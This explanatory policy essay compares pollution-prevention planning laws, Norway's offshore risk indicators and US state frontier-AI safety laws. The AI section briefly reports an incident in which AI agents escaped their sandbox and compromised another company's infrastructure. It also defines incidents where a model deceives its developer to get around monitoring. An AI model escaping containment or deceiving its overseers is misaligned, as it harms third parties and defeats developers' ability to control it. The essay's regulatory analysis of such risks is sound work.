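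Some participants in the Harvard workshop had expected the effects to grow. Lessons from planning may take years to reach a plant's engineers, who may be able to use them only when the firm designs its next product or production line.

### Four explanations for a fading effect

Plants may run out of cheap improvements. The metal shop can fit a lid in the first year and change its solvent in the third, but further improvements may require a new production line. Many workshop participants thought the largest environmental gains require major investment or a different business strategy, and doubted that planning alone would lead firms to make such changes.

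Planning may also become routine. Participants warned that without new attitudes or strong enough incentives, firms might write plans without serious effort. The shop's staff could copy the last plan and change the date, even if a profitable improvement was still available.

Alternatively, other states may catch up. Bui suggests that information leaked from early to late states, so plants in the late states had already made the easy reductions when their own programmes began. That would explain the programmes' small effect in those states, but her data fit this explanation poorly. Average releases were higher in the late states than in the early ones, although she writes elsewhere that the late states' plants started out cleaner. Early states also offered more technical help and grants, while late states relied more on fees and penalties, which may have worked less well.

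Bui also suggests that the threat of stricter law receded. Firms may cut their releases to persuade legislators that regulation is unnecessary. Apart from the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, no new controls on toxic releases followed the first state programmes, so firms may have stopped worrying about stricter law.

Release data can separate some of these explanations if researchers look at each group of plants as well as the gap between them. Suppose two plants each release 100,000 pounds a year, and three years after the law the plant under it is at 70,000 and the other at 90,000. The gap is then 20,000 pounds. Five years later, there are several possibilities:

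| Plant with the law | Plant without it | Gap | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 90,000 | 20,000 | The gain lasted, with no further progress |
| 70,000 | 70,000 | 0 | The other plant caught up |
| 90,000 | 90,000 | 0 | The first plant slid back |

The estimated effect disappears in both of the last two rows, but the plant under the law got worse only in the last one. If the effect disappeared because the plant without the law caught up, the law still brought the reduction forward by several years and prevented pollution in the meantime. A regulator who looked only at the difference between the two plants might repeal a law that had worked.

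Releases level off both when plants run out of worthwhile improvements and when planning becomes routine, so release data can't distinguish the two. The number of prevention activities would probably fall in both cases too. To tell them apart, someone would have to visit plants whose progress had stopped and look for worthwhile improvements that their plans had missed. Neither study includes such an audit of plan quality.

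Bui offers the receding threat only as a possible reason for what she found, and did not test it. The explanation could in principle be tested by checking whether releases fall again when a legislature debates stricter controls.

### Firms that changed their reports

Both studies depend on figures that firms report about themselves. Fung and O'Rourke call these industry estimates and say that inspectors visit only about 3% of firms a year. Bui found signs that firms adjusted their reports to suit the rules. In states that adopted their laws early, plants that had to pay filing fees reported higher releases, and she thinks they may have become more careful not to under-report rather than polluting more. Penalties for failing to report were associated with lower reported releases only for chemicals that regulators could check more easily.

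A law can therefore raise or lower the reported figures without changing the pollution. If firms report more honestly at first and become careless later, the record could show a late improvement that never happened.

### Studies that found less

Other attempts to improve firms' management had weaker results, though none was a state planning law. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 manufacturing sites in which Richard Andrews and colleagues studied firms that had set up environmental management systems because their customers demanded it. Managers at these firms reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, spills and leaks than managers at firms without a system, but not on other measures. Managers who have paid for a system may also be inclined to say it works.

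Jason Scott Johnston studied a voluntary programme that EPA set up with the metal finishing industry in 1998. About 300 firms joined and showed large improvements since 1992, but many of these came before the programme existed, and Johnston concluded that the programme's effect was limited at best. Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson found that water quality in Boston's Charles River improved greatly after an EPA clean-up initiative, and argued that inspections and enforcement caused much of the improvement. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* reports that earlier studies of voluntary programmes also disagree, and that some found no effect or even harm.

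These results are compatible with Bennear's because a mandatory law also reaches reluctant firms, which rarely join voluntary programmes and probably have more cheap improvements left to find.

### From routine pollution to rare disasters

Requiring firms to plan, but not to act on their plans, is likely to work better for routine pollution than for disasters. A plant that releases less solvent also buys less and can see the saving in its accounts within a year, while replacing a corroded pipe before it bursts brings no such visible saving. Shipping, aviation and chemical safety rules do require firms to act on their plans, which may make up for some of the difference.

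Nobody has shown that planning rules have a comparable effect on disasters, and the evidence would be hard to get. The Transportation Research Board, part of the US National Academies, says in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* that a rule's effect is inherently difficult to assess when its main purpose is to prevent failures that are already rare.

A rough calculation shows how difficult it is to detect that a law's effect has ended. American chemical plants now have about 7 reportable accidents per 1,000 plants each year. Suppose a group of states with 3,000 plants passes a law that prevents a quarter of these accidents for six years and then stops working. The states would expect about 95 accidents in the first six years and 126 in the next six. The gap of 31 is only about twice the difference that chance alone would typically produce, so after twelve years a researcher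 could only just detect that the effect had gone. Explosions on the scale of Texas City are too rare for such a comparison, even if every state were included.

A lack of evidence that a safety rule works can lead regulators to weaken it. In its proposal to cut back the chemical accident rules, published in the Federal Register (2026), EPA lists among its considerations removing burdens where no specific data show that the rules reduce accidental releases. But if regulators count only disasters, they might never get such data, even for a rule that prevents a fair share of them. To learn within a few years whether a safety rule is still working, they would need a leading indicator closely connected to the disaster they want to prevent.

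## Norwegian offshore oil: a yearly measure of risk

Norway's offshore safety regulator has tried since 2000 to measure the risk of very rare disasters. Its yearly programme, "Trends in risk level" (RNNP, from its Norwegian initials), combines counts of near-misses with tests of safety equipment and a survey of workers. The regulator has kept the core of the method nearly unchanged, which provides about 25 years of evidence on how an industry and its regulator respond to such figures.

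### An argument about whether safety was getting worse

The Norwegian oil industry went through large reorganisations in the late 1990s. Unions said safety was suffering, while employers said it had never been better and pointed to the number of injuries that kept people off work. The authorities lacked the information to judge for themselves, according to *Trends in Risk Level* (2018), Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's presentation of the yearly risk measure.

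Injury counts could not settle the argument, because they measure little of the risk of an explosion, as BP later learned at Texas City. Counting disasters would not have settled it either, because they became too rare. More than 170 people died in major accidents between 1970 and 1985, 123 of them on the *Alexander Kielland* platform in 1980. But the latest yearly report by the regulator, now called the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority or "Havtil", lists no major accident on an offshore installation since 1990, though it treats helicopter crashes separately (Havtil, 2026).

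The regulator decided in 1999 to develop a broader measure and published the first report in 2001, covering 1996–2000. A "Safety Forum" of unions, employers and authorities approves each report and any change of method. Vinnem (2025), in *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas*, writes that both sides quickly accepted the figures as objective, although they showed that the risk was not low at all. Vinnem is not a neutral judge of the method's success because he helped develop it, though he has also criticised it.

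### What companies report

Companies supply much of the data, some because they have to and some voluntarily. The regulator sorts events into about twenty "defined situations of hazard and accident". Ten of these could develop into a major accident on an installation. These ten include leaks of oil or gas, loss of control over a well, ships on a collision course and damage to a platform's structure. A leak counts only if it exceeds 0.1 kg per second, because the programme's designers thought smaller ones could not cause a major accident. Vinnem now thinks this assumption may need slight revision.

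In 2025 there were 32 such near-misses: 15 well incidents, six cases of damage to structures or marine systems, five leaks, three collisions with service vessels and three ships on a collision course. A Havtil press release gives the total as 34, perhaps because it includes two pipeline leaks outside the platforms' safety zones.

Companies also report how often their safety barriers fail in routine tests. A barrier is a safeguard that prevents an event or limits the harm. For example, staff release test gas near a detector and record whether it responds. The industry has set its own norm for each type of equipment, usually a maximum failure rate of 1 or 2%. In 2025 the average platform met the norm for gas detectors but not for the valves that release fire-fighting water. The three-year average failure rate for the safety valves deep inside wells has been above the 2% norm since 2013.

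Every two years, offshore workers also receive a questionnaire about their working conditions, their health and the accidents they fear. In 2025, 6,349 people answered, which Havtil estimates to be about a quarter of the workforce by hours worked. More than 40% of them believed inadequate maintenance had made their workplace less safe.

### Turning near-misses into one number

A leak and a drifting ship are hard to add together, so the regulator gives each event a weight. The weight is the number of deaths to expect, on average, from an event of that type and severity on that type of installation. The calculation is:

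R = Σ (n × v) / H

Here n is the number of events of one type on one type of installation, v is their weight, and H is hours worked. If H is in units of 100 million hours, R has the same unit as the industry's usual fatal accident rate. R estimates how many people would have died, on average, if the year's near-misses had run their course many times, rather than counting actual deaths.

The regulator bases the weights on risk assessments of real installations. A leak's risk is roughly proportional to its flow, so a leak of 2 kg per second counts about twenty times as much as one of 0.1 kg per second. Specialists assess especially serious incidents individually. In 2025 they assessed one in which water mixed with gas gushed up through a drill floor and the gas spread to several parts of the installation.

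The following example uses three types of event and invented weights. The crews work 50 million hours in each year.

| Event | Invented weight | Events in year 1 | Expected deaths | Events in year 2 | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas leak | 0.01 | 10 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Serious well incident | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Ship on collision course | 0.005 | 20 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.05 |
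| Total | | 31 | 0.50 | 17 | 0.70 |

Dividing by 0.5 (50 million hours) gives 1.0 for the first year and 1.4 for the second. The number of events fell by almost half, but the indicator rose by 40% because of one extra well incident. The regulator also publishes a three-year average to reduce such swings, and it sets the 2005 value at 100 so that readers can follow the trend.

The result can depend heavily on the weights. If the weight for a ship on a collision course were 0.03 instead of 0.005, the total would fall from 1.00 to 0.95 between the same two years, a small improvement.

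### The campaign against leaks

The programme's leak count is its best-documented example of a measurement that led to action. Leaks above 0.1 kg per second had risen to 42 in 2000. The industry's trade association responded with a project to cut the number to half the 2000–2002 average by the end of 2005. Its acting safety director described the project to the US Chemical Safety Board in *Statement from the Norwegian Oil Industry Association (OLF)* (Nistov, 2012).

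The project addressed the condition of equipment, behaviour and managers' attention. It set up a common reporting standard and a shared database of leaks. Its leader, Øyvin Halle, thought the most important step was that managers put leaks on the agenda and held working meetings with crews offshore. Equinor (2005), then called Statoil, reported that its serious leaks fell from 27 in 2002 to 12 in 2004. Equinor (2006) later put the industry's total for 2005 at fewer than 16.

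| Year | Leaks above 0.1 kg per second |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 42 |
| 2005 | fewer than 16 |
| 2008 | 14 |
| 2012 | 6 |
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 5 |
| 2025 | 5 |

The association then aimed for an average of ten leaks a year in 2006–2008. Nistov reports that the industry reached this target in 2007, although the three-year average could not be known until the end of 2008. There were 14 leaks in 2008. The industry chose that bad year as the baseline for its next target, a 25% cut by 2011. This works out at 10.5 leaks, slightly more than the earlier target of ten, with three more years to reach it.

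It met the new target but considered the result unsatisfactory, so it started another project, with a different method, to cut leaks by a further 25% by 2014. Analysts studied the companies' investigation reports on leaks from 2008 to 2011 and compared the number of leaks with the number of work permits and the number of valves, joints and other places where a leak could start. In 2012 there were six leaks. The count then stayed between five and ten a year for about a decade. Havtil described leaks as "concerning" in the headline of its *RNNP* report for 2021, but by 2023 the count was down to four.

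The fall from 42 to fewer than 16 is far too large to be chance, and it followed a campaign aimed at exactly this problem. That makes it better evidence than a general decline in accidents after a new law. But there was no comparison group, and the regulator was also pressing the industry to improve, so the figures cannot show how much of the fall came from the association's project.

### Too few leaks to measure

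The campaign's success made the indicator less useful. Nistov's statement recommends about a dozen observations per period, but the whole Norwegian sector now has only five leaks a year. If the true rate doubled to ten a year, the count in a given year would reach ten only a little more than half the time. Even the rise in 2008 may have been chance, since at a constant rate of ten a year, a count of 14 or more would occur about one year in seven.

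Havtil has the same difficulty with the combined indicator and now puts less emphasis on single years. It tests whether a year's result differs from the average of the previous ten. This baseline moves forward every year, as an airline's alert levels do, but because it covers ten years, a slow deterioration is less likely to go undetected.

Barrier tests provide much more data, because a platform tests its detectors and valves whether or not anything leaks. The regulator treats them as leading indicators, since a shutdown valve that fails a test could let a later leak turn into a disaster. The overall failure rate depends on how it is averaged. If one platform fails one of its 10 tests and another fails one of its 190, the average of their failure rates is about 5%, but the failure rate for all 200 tests is 1%. Havtil publishes both figures in its main report.

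The combined indicator improved slightly in 2025, but it doesn't include barrier tests or maintenance. A regulator who looked only at this indicator would have missed that the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations nearly doubled that year, and that several installations fell behind their own schedules for safety-critical work. It is less clear how much the backlog adds to the risk. Nistov doubted that anyone could show a strong correlation between a company's backlog and its risk of a major accident, and preferred to use the failure rates of the barriers themselves.

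### Much attention, but no documented change in the law

The regulator, Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, says it uses the figures to plan inspections, develop requirements and advise its ministry. Its latest yearly report says only that the programme "may" help to identify areas for amending regulations. Neither document gives an example of a regulation it changed because of an indicator, and none of the programme's stated objectives calls for a review of the rules when an indicator reaches a particular value. The documented effects are on attention, inspections and industry projects.

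Norwegian law depends less on amendments than most. It mainly sets goals and, like OSHA's rule for chemical plants, relies on current industry standards for the details. For nearly 25 years it has also required companies to improve their safety management continuously, so a company that fails to improve is, in principle, breaking the law.

RNNP gives the regulator evidence of such a standstill across the industry. Near-misses fell from about 100 a year just after 2000 to a little under 40 a year, where they stayed for most of the decade after 2013. Vinnem thinks operators increasingly settle for "good enough", for example by reusing an old risk assessment when they build a new installation. An international standard permits this, but he considers it contrary to the Norwegian duty to improve.

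He suspects that the fall in oil prices was partly responsible, because suppliers had to renegotiate their contracts on worse terms. The consultancy Safetec concluded in a 2023 report that these terms would increase the risk of major accidents. But most of the indicators had levelled off by 2013, and oil stayed above $100 a barrel until mid-2014. The industry may also have already made its cheaper improvements, as the factories under state planning laws may have done. A national count of near-misses can't show which explanation is right.

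### Under-reporting, weights and trust

An indicator that affects a company's reputation or its managers' bonuses gives people a reason not to report incidents. Nistov's statement acknowledges this, and also describes a leak that went unnoticed for a long time because everyone concentrated on an injury in the same event. The threshold also makes underreporting possible, because someone has to estimate the size of each leak, and an estimate of 0.09 kg per second keeps it out of the count. The American register of toxic releases has the same weakness.

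The programme has some protection against underreporting. Large leaks are harder to hide than small ones, which is one reason to count only leaks above a threshold. The regulator also checks companies' reports against its own databases. The survey asks workers whether they feel pressure not to report incidents that could "mess up the statistics", and their answers were more favourable in 2025 than in 2023. These answers are useful independent evidence, although workers who feel such pressure may also be less willing to complete the survey.

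The weights are a deeper problem because they come from theoretical risk assessments, and Norway has had too few disasters to test them. The regulator, Havtil, last amended them in 2020 to reflect newer knowledge. The method also assumes that fewer and milder near-misses mean better control of major accident risk, which Havtil calls a hypothesis in its own presentation. Leading indicators don't avoid the problem. *Monitoring major accident risk in offshore oil and gas activities* (Thorsen and Njå, 2014) points out that they are hard to choose because researchers and practitioners disagree about what causes major accidents. Havtil responds that the combined indicator only supplements the separate ones, and that conclusions should rest on several kinds of evidence.

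The programme built trust between unions and employers early on, but Vinnem reports that this trust has gradually deteriorated. According to Havtil's *Annual Report 2025*, the Ministry of Energy set up a group of interested parties in 2025 to agree on a shared assessment of offshore safety, and the group was due to report in the first half of 2026. RNNP had already existed for 25 years to provide such an assessment. The parties can evidently agree on the number of leaks and still disagree about whether companies are doing enough.

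Vinnem proposes a wider indicator that would also cover injuries, barriers and the survey. He admits it would be harder to explain and would depend on even more weights. He also wants separate results for each of the larger companies. When the regulator has compared companies in the past, it has used anonymous codes, so each company could find its own position but the public could not tell which companies needed to improve.

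### Two schemes for individual firms

A single company has too few near-misses to copy the national indicator, so it needs measures closer to its daily work. The American Petroleum Institute published a scheme for refineries and petrochemical plants in 2010, known as RP 754, after the Chemical Safety Board recommended one in response to Texas City. It divides indicators into four tiers:

| Tier | What the company counts | Example |
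|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the more serious consequences | A fire that badly injures a worker |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A smaller leak that causes a minor injury |
| 3 | Challenges to the safety systems | Pressure that rises above its safe limit |
| 4 | Performance of the management system | Overdue inspections |

The top two tiers have common definitions, so companies can publish and compare their results. The lower two tiers could give the earliest warning, but each plant chooses its own indicators for them and normally keeps the figures internal.

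Britain's Health and Safety Executive took a different approach in its 2006 guide *Developing process safety indicators*, known as HSG254. For each important barrier, a company chooses one leading and one lagging indicator. For an alarm that warns of an overfull tank, the leading indicator might be the share of alarm tests that staff carry out on time. The lagging indicator might be the number of times the alarm fails when the tank is too full. The company also sets a tolerance for the leading indicator, and managers must hear about any result outside it.

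The pair can show what needs to change. If staff skip tests and the alarm fails, the company should first enforce its existing schedule. If they do every test on time and the alarm still fails, the schedule, the test or the alarm is inadequate, and the company has to revise its plan. However, HSG254 is guidance for firms, and such a failure does not oblige the regulator to review its own requirements.

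## California, New York and Illinois: safety frameworks for AI developers

The laws in California, New York and Illinois let each large AI developer decide what to promise in its safety framework. The developer must publish the framework, and the state can sue if the developer breaks those promises.

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he called it a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework.

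New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to change it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought the bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough. The amending bill, printed in January (New York State Senate, 2026), replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026. Illinois enacted its version, Senate Bill 315, on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's yearly outside audit as a significant step beyond the other two laws.

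The three laws mostly turn existing practice into a legal duty. California's legislators noted in the bill that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed.

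### Which developers the laws cover

A general-purpose model counts as a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training that modifies the model. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Only large developers have to write a safety framework. Smaller ones must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clauses apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that conceals an incident cannot be fined under them.

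The revenue test can exempt a start-up from needing a framework even if it has raised billions from investors and trained a huge model, as long as it has nothing to sell yet. The computing test's weakness is that its threshold is fixed while developers use more computing every year. Only a handful of models exceed it now, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law firm adds that a developer can't avoid these laws by moving its office, because they apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states.

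### What a framework must contain

A framework must cover the same ten topics in all three states. The developer must describe how it assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews the assessment and safeguards before it releases the model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also describe how it uses outside assessors, protects its unreleased models from theft, responds to incidents, and manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The remaining topics are internal governance, the use of recognised standards, and how the developer updates the framework.

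The laws address catastrophic risks, which they define as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

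None of the laws sets a threshold for dangerous capabilities or a minimum safeguard. AI developers must describe their thresholds but don't need scientific support for them, whereas meat plants need it for the critical limits they set. New York's law is slightly stricter because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic.

A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators by the time it releases each new or substantially modified model, even if its framework has not changed. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer set that alternative schedule itself, while the New York and Illinois clauses provide for the agency's agreement.

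| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Registration with the state | None | From January 2027, renewed every two years | From January 2027, renewed yearly |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Where the report goes | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
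| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The Illinois penalties in the table come from an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In all three states, the attorney general has to sue to collect the penalties in the table. New York's new office can also fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to register, and Illinois's engrossed bill gives the state agency the same power.

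A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. The federal workplace regulator proposed $87 million in penalties against BP over the Texas City refinery. An AI developer that broke its framework in several ways could pay more than $1 million. For a large company, though, the publicity would probably matter more than the fine.

The attorney general also has to find out about the violation, and Boeing's experience suggests that protecting employees who report problems matters. California's law and Illinois's engrossed bill protect employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on what the company has done about them. New York's amended act has no such section, although other employment law may protect some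 of these employees.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

The laws list four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model, but each counts only if it causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

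In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Institute for Law & AI, *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center*, 2026). If nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, the incident probably did not fall under California's first three categories of critical incident. Whether it fell under the fourth would depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI itself, whether the test was meant to provoke such behaviour, and how much the episode increased catastrophic risk. The state's count of critical incidents may therefore omit a serious escape from a developer's control.

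Norway's offshore regulator counts gas leaks whether or not they hurt anyone. The American states will mostly count incidents that have caused harm, so the yearly total could stay at zero for years while escapes by AI models became more common.

### Who can change each requirement

All three laws require a developer to "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework at least once a year, and let the developer decide what is appropriate. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change at any point.

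Changing a framework takes more work than leaving it alone. An AI developer must publicly justify each material change, but if it reviews the framework and concludes that no change is needed, it doesn't have to record or publish anything. A meat plant must at least record its review. The penalty clauses also don't list skipping the review as a violation, although a developer whose framework promises a yearly review could still break the law by not following the framework.

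All three laws also require the framework to describe "any criteria that trigger updates". A developer could use this clause for indicator-based revision by promising, for example, to review the framework whenever its agents escape a test environment twice in a quarter or a model's score on a test of biological knowledge rises by a set amount. The promise would be enforceable because the developer must comply with its framework. But the word "any" suggests that a developer with no such criteria doesn't have to create them, and no official can require a particular threshold.

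The reference to outside standards could also keep frameworks current, as OSHA's reference to good engineering practice can for chemical plants. But the AI laws are looser, because they require a developer to describe how it approaches incorporating standards. A new standard therefore binds the developer only as far as its framework says.

State agencies have less power over these requirements, and New York's has the most. The rulemaker there is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office may adopt rules to carry out the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The act's examples include requiring more information after a critical incident and requiring developers to send the office their frameworks.

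The office could probably use this power to require reports of near-misses, such as an agent that escapes without hurting anyone. Its authority to set a maximum level of risk or require a particular safeguard is much less clear, because the act's examples all concern information. A developer could argue in court that such a rule went beyond carrying out the act.

California's emergency services office can adopt rules only to recognise equivalent federal requirements for incident reports. Illinois's agency can specify how developers register and can recognise equivalent federal law. Neither has a general power like New York's to add reporting duties, so requiring developers to report near-misses in California or Illinois would probably need new legislation.

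By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider whether a firm can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether an outsider could verify this. It could suggest raising the 10^26 threshold, for example, or adding a spending test so that the law covers a rich start-up with no revenue. But the department only advises, and the Legislature has no deadline for acting on the advice.

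The department doesn't have to review the ten topics or the definition of a critical incident, where new kinds of failure are likely to expose gaps. In New York and Illinois, by contrast, agencies must publish yearly reports that may recommend updates to any part of the law, starting in January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. All three states require yearly reviews, but none requires its legislature to revise the law in response to a measured quantity.

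New York showed that a legislature can move quickly when it replaced the text of its law about three months after the governor signed it. But the governor had made a deal with the legislature in advance, and developers had not yet built their compliance around the law. The similar wording of the three states' laws could also make later changes harder. If Illinois alone changed its definition of a critical incident, developers would complain of inconsistent rules, so each state may wait for the others.

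### How a developer may lawfully weaken its framework

All three laws let a developer weaken its framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until two named safeguards have passed an outside test. A rival then releases a similar model before the second safeguard is ready. If the company releases its own model, it has broken its framework and the attorney general can sue. But if it first changes the framework to require only one safeguard, it can release the model, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

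The 30 days start when the company makes the change, so the weaker version could apply for almost a month before the public saw it. If the company released its model during that period, a court might have to decide whether the company should have followed the published version or the new one.

A revised framework must still describe the company's approach to all ten topics. The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about its management of catastrophic risk, although the laws exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's act also leaves duties under other laws in place. But none of the laws requires the company's reasons for a change to be good or lets an official reject them, whereas Europe's chemical safety authorities have more power to intervene.

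The laws also give developers a reason to promise less. A company risks a fine if it commits to a precise safeguard and fails to provide it, but a violation is much harder to show if the company promised only to "apply appropriate mitigations". The firms in Coglianese and Lazer's model had a similar reason not to look for hazards.

A ban on weakening commitments could make this worse. If a developer could never withdraw a commitment, its lawyers would advise against making any that went beyond the minimum. Some commitments also turn out to be mistaken, for instance if researchers find that a test doesn't measure real danger. A developer that is free to revise its commitments can drop useful tests as well as useless ones, and outsiders can judge which it has done only from the reasons it publishes. A compromise would be to allow weakening only after notice, so that officials and outside experts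 could examine the reasons before the change took effect, but none of the three laws does this.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's revisions

On 24 February 2026, less than two months after California's law took effect, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

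The revision was a complete rewrite that put more weight on disclosure. Anthropic built it around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which describe planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the risks from its models. Outsiders may therefore learn more about these risks but have less assurance that the company will stop if the risks are too high.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, titled its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. The best argument for the change is that a pause by one developer does little good if less careful rivals carry on and take the lead. The argument against it is that rivals are often close behind, so the company may keep going when it is most tempted to cut corners. Which argument is stronger depends partly on whether other developers would also pause if one did, which nobody has tested.

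The new condition is also harder to check. An auditor can examine a company's safeguards, but to judge whether the company has a "significant lead", the auditor would have to know how advanced its competitors' unreleased models are.

California's law would allow a developer to make the same change in its statutory framework, as long as it published the new text and its reasons in time. The updating clauses may not apply at all to a pledge in a separate document. A developer can keep a voluntary policy alongside its statutory framework, and the law requires it to comply only with the framework. The ban on misleading statements would still cover what the developer says about catastrophic risk in the voluntary policy, but it doesn't stop the developer from openly withdrawing a pledge.

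OpenAI's revisions after July 2026 went in the other direction. It had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May. In August, after the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause was a temporary tightening prompted by an incident rather than a yearly review.

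If OpenAI materially changes its statutory framework, it must publish the new version and justify the changes, even if they all make the framework stricter, but a pause in training may not involve any change to the text. A developer can therefore introduce emergency controls after an incident and drop them once public attention has moved on, without having to publish anything, unless it has written them into its framework. To find out whether the lessons of July have lasting effect, an outsider would have to compare the framework before and after the rewrite, and then check later that the company still follows the new parts.

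### What the Illinois audit checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the only one of the three laws that requires an outsider to carry out such a check. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, a large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result.

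Under the law, the audit covers compliance with "this Section", meaning the section on safety frameworks. The auditor therefore checks whether the developer has a framework that covers the ten topics, follows it, reviews it every year, publishes changes with reasons, and issues the required reports on new models. The audit doesn't cover the duty to report critical incidents to the state, which is in another section. The framework must still describe how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents, and the auditor checks that it does.

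The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a framework requires a panel of five scientists to review every model before release and block any that gives "significant" help to a weapons maker. The auditor can check that the panel met, saw the test results and had the power to block a release. But the developer may still pass if the panel defines "significant" so narrowly that it never blocks anything.

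Two provisions could lead the auditor to look beyond the documents. The audit report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has given enough authority to the senior staff responsible. This assessment may reveal that nobody has the power to carry out the framework. The section also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an auditor may need to judge how large the risk is to check compliance. An auditor could rely on these provisions to go deeper, but could probably also defend a narrow check of documents.

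The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and may recommend better ways to ensure compliance. The section doesn't require the developer to correct a deviation by a set date or respond to a recommendation. OSHA's rule does require a response to each finding, yet the findings at Texas City stayed open. In Illinois, the main pressure to correct a deviation will come from the attorney general, who can sue, and from next year's auditor, who can report the same problem again.

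The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

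The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years after that. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the law still allows the developer to redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer decides what fits these categories, though it must describe the redactions and give reasons for them where it safely can. The audit section gives officials no right to demand the unredacted report. Legislators evidently expected that officials might sometimes obtain one, though, because another section exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public records requests.

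This could matter most where the findings are most serious. If an auditor finds that a model's safeguards fail against a particular attack, publishing the details would help attackers. A developer would be right to withhold those details from the public, but the same exemption lets it withhold them from the officials who are supposed to enforce the law. Illinois could fix this by requiring developers to give the full report to a few cleared officials. It already restricts access to the reports on internal use in this way.

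### Whether federal law will replace the state laws

Congress could preempt all three laws by passing a federal law that displaces state law on the same subject. California's act expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

The dispute intensified in June 2026. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI the day before OpenAI published its own federal proposal on 2 June. Around the same time, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Crowell & Moring, the administration's regime for frontier models is voluntary, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how much computing brings a model under it.

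OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues for federal rules by citing growing risks from cyberattacks, biological misuse and AI that speeds up its own development. According to Khan, the company proposes a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Congress would then take over from the states in updating these rules.

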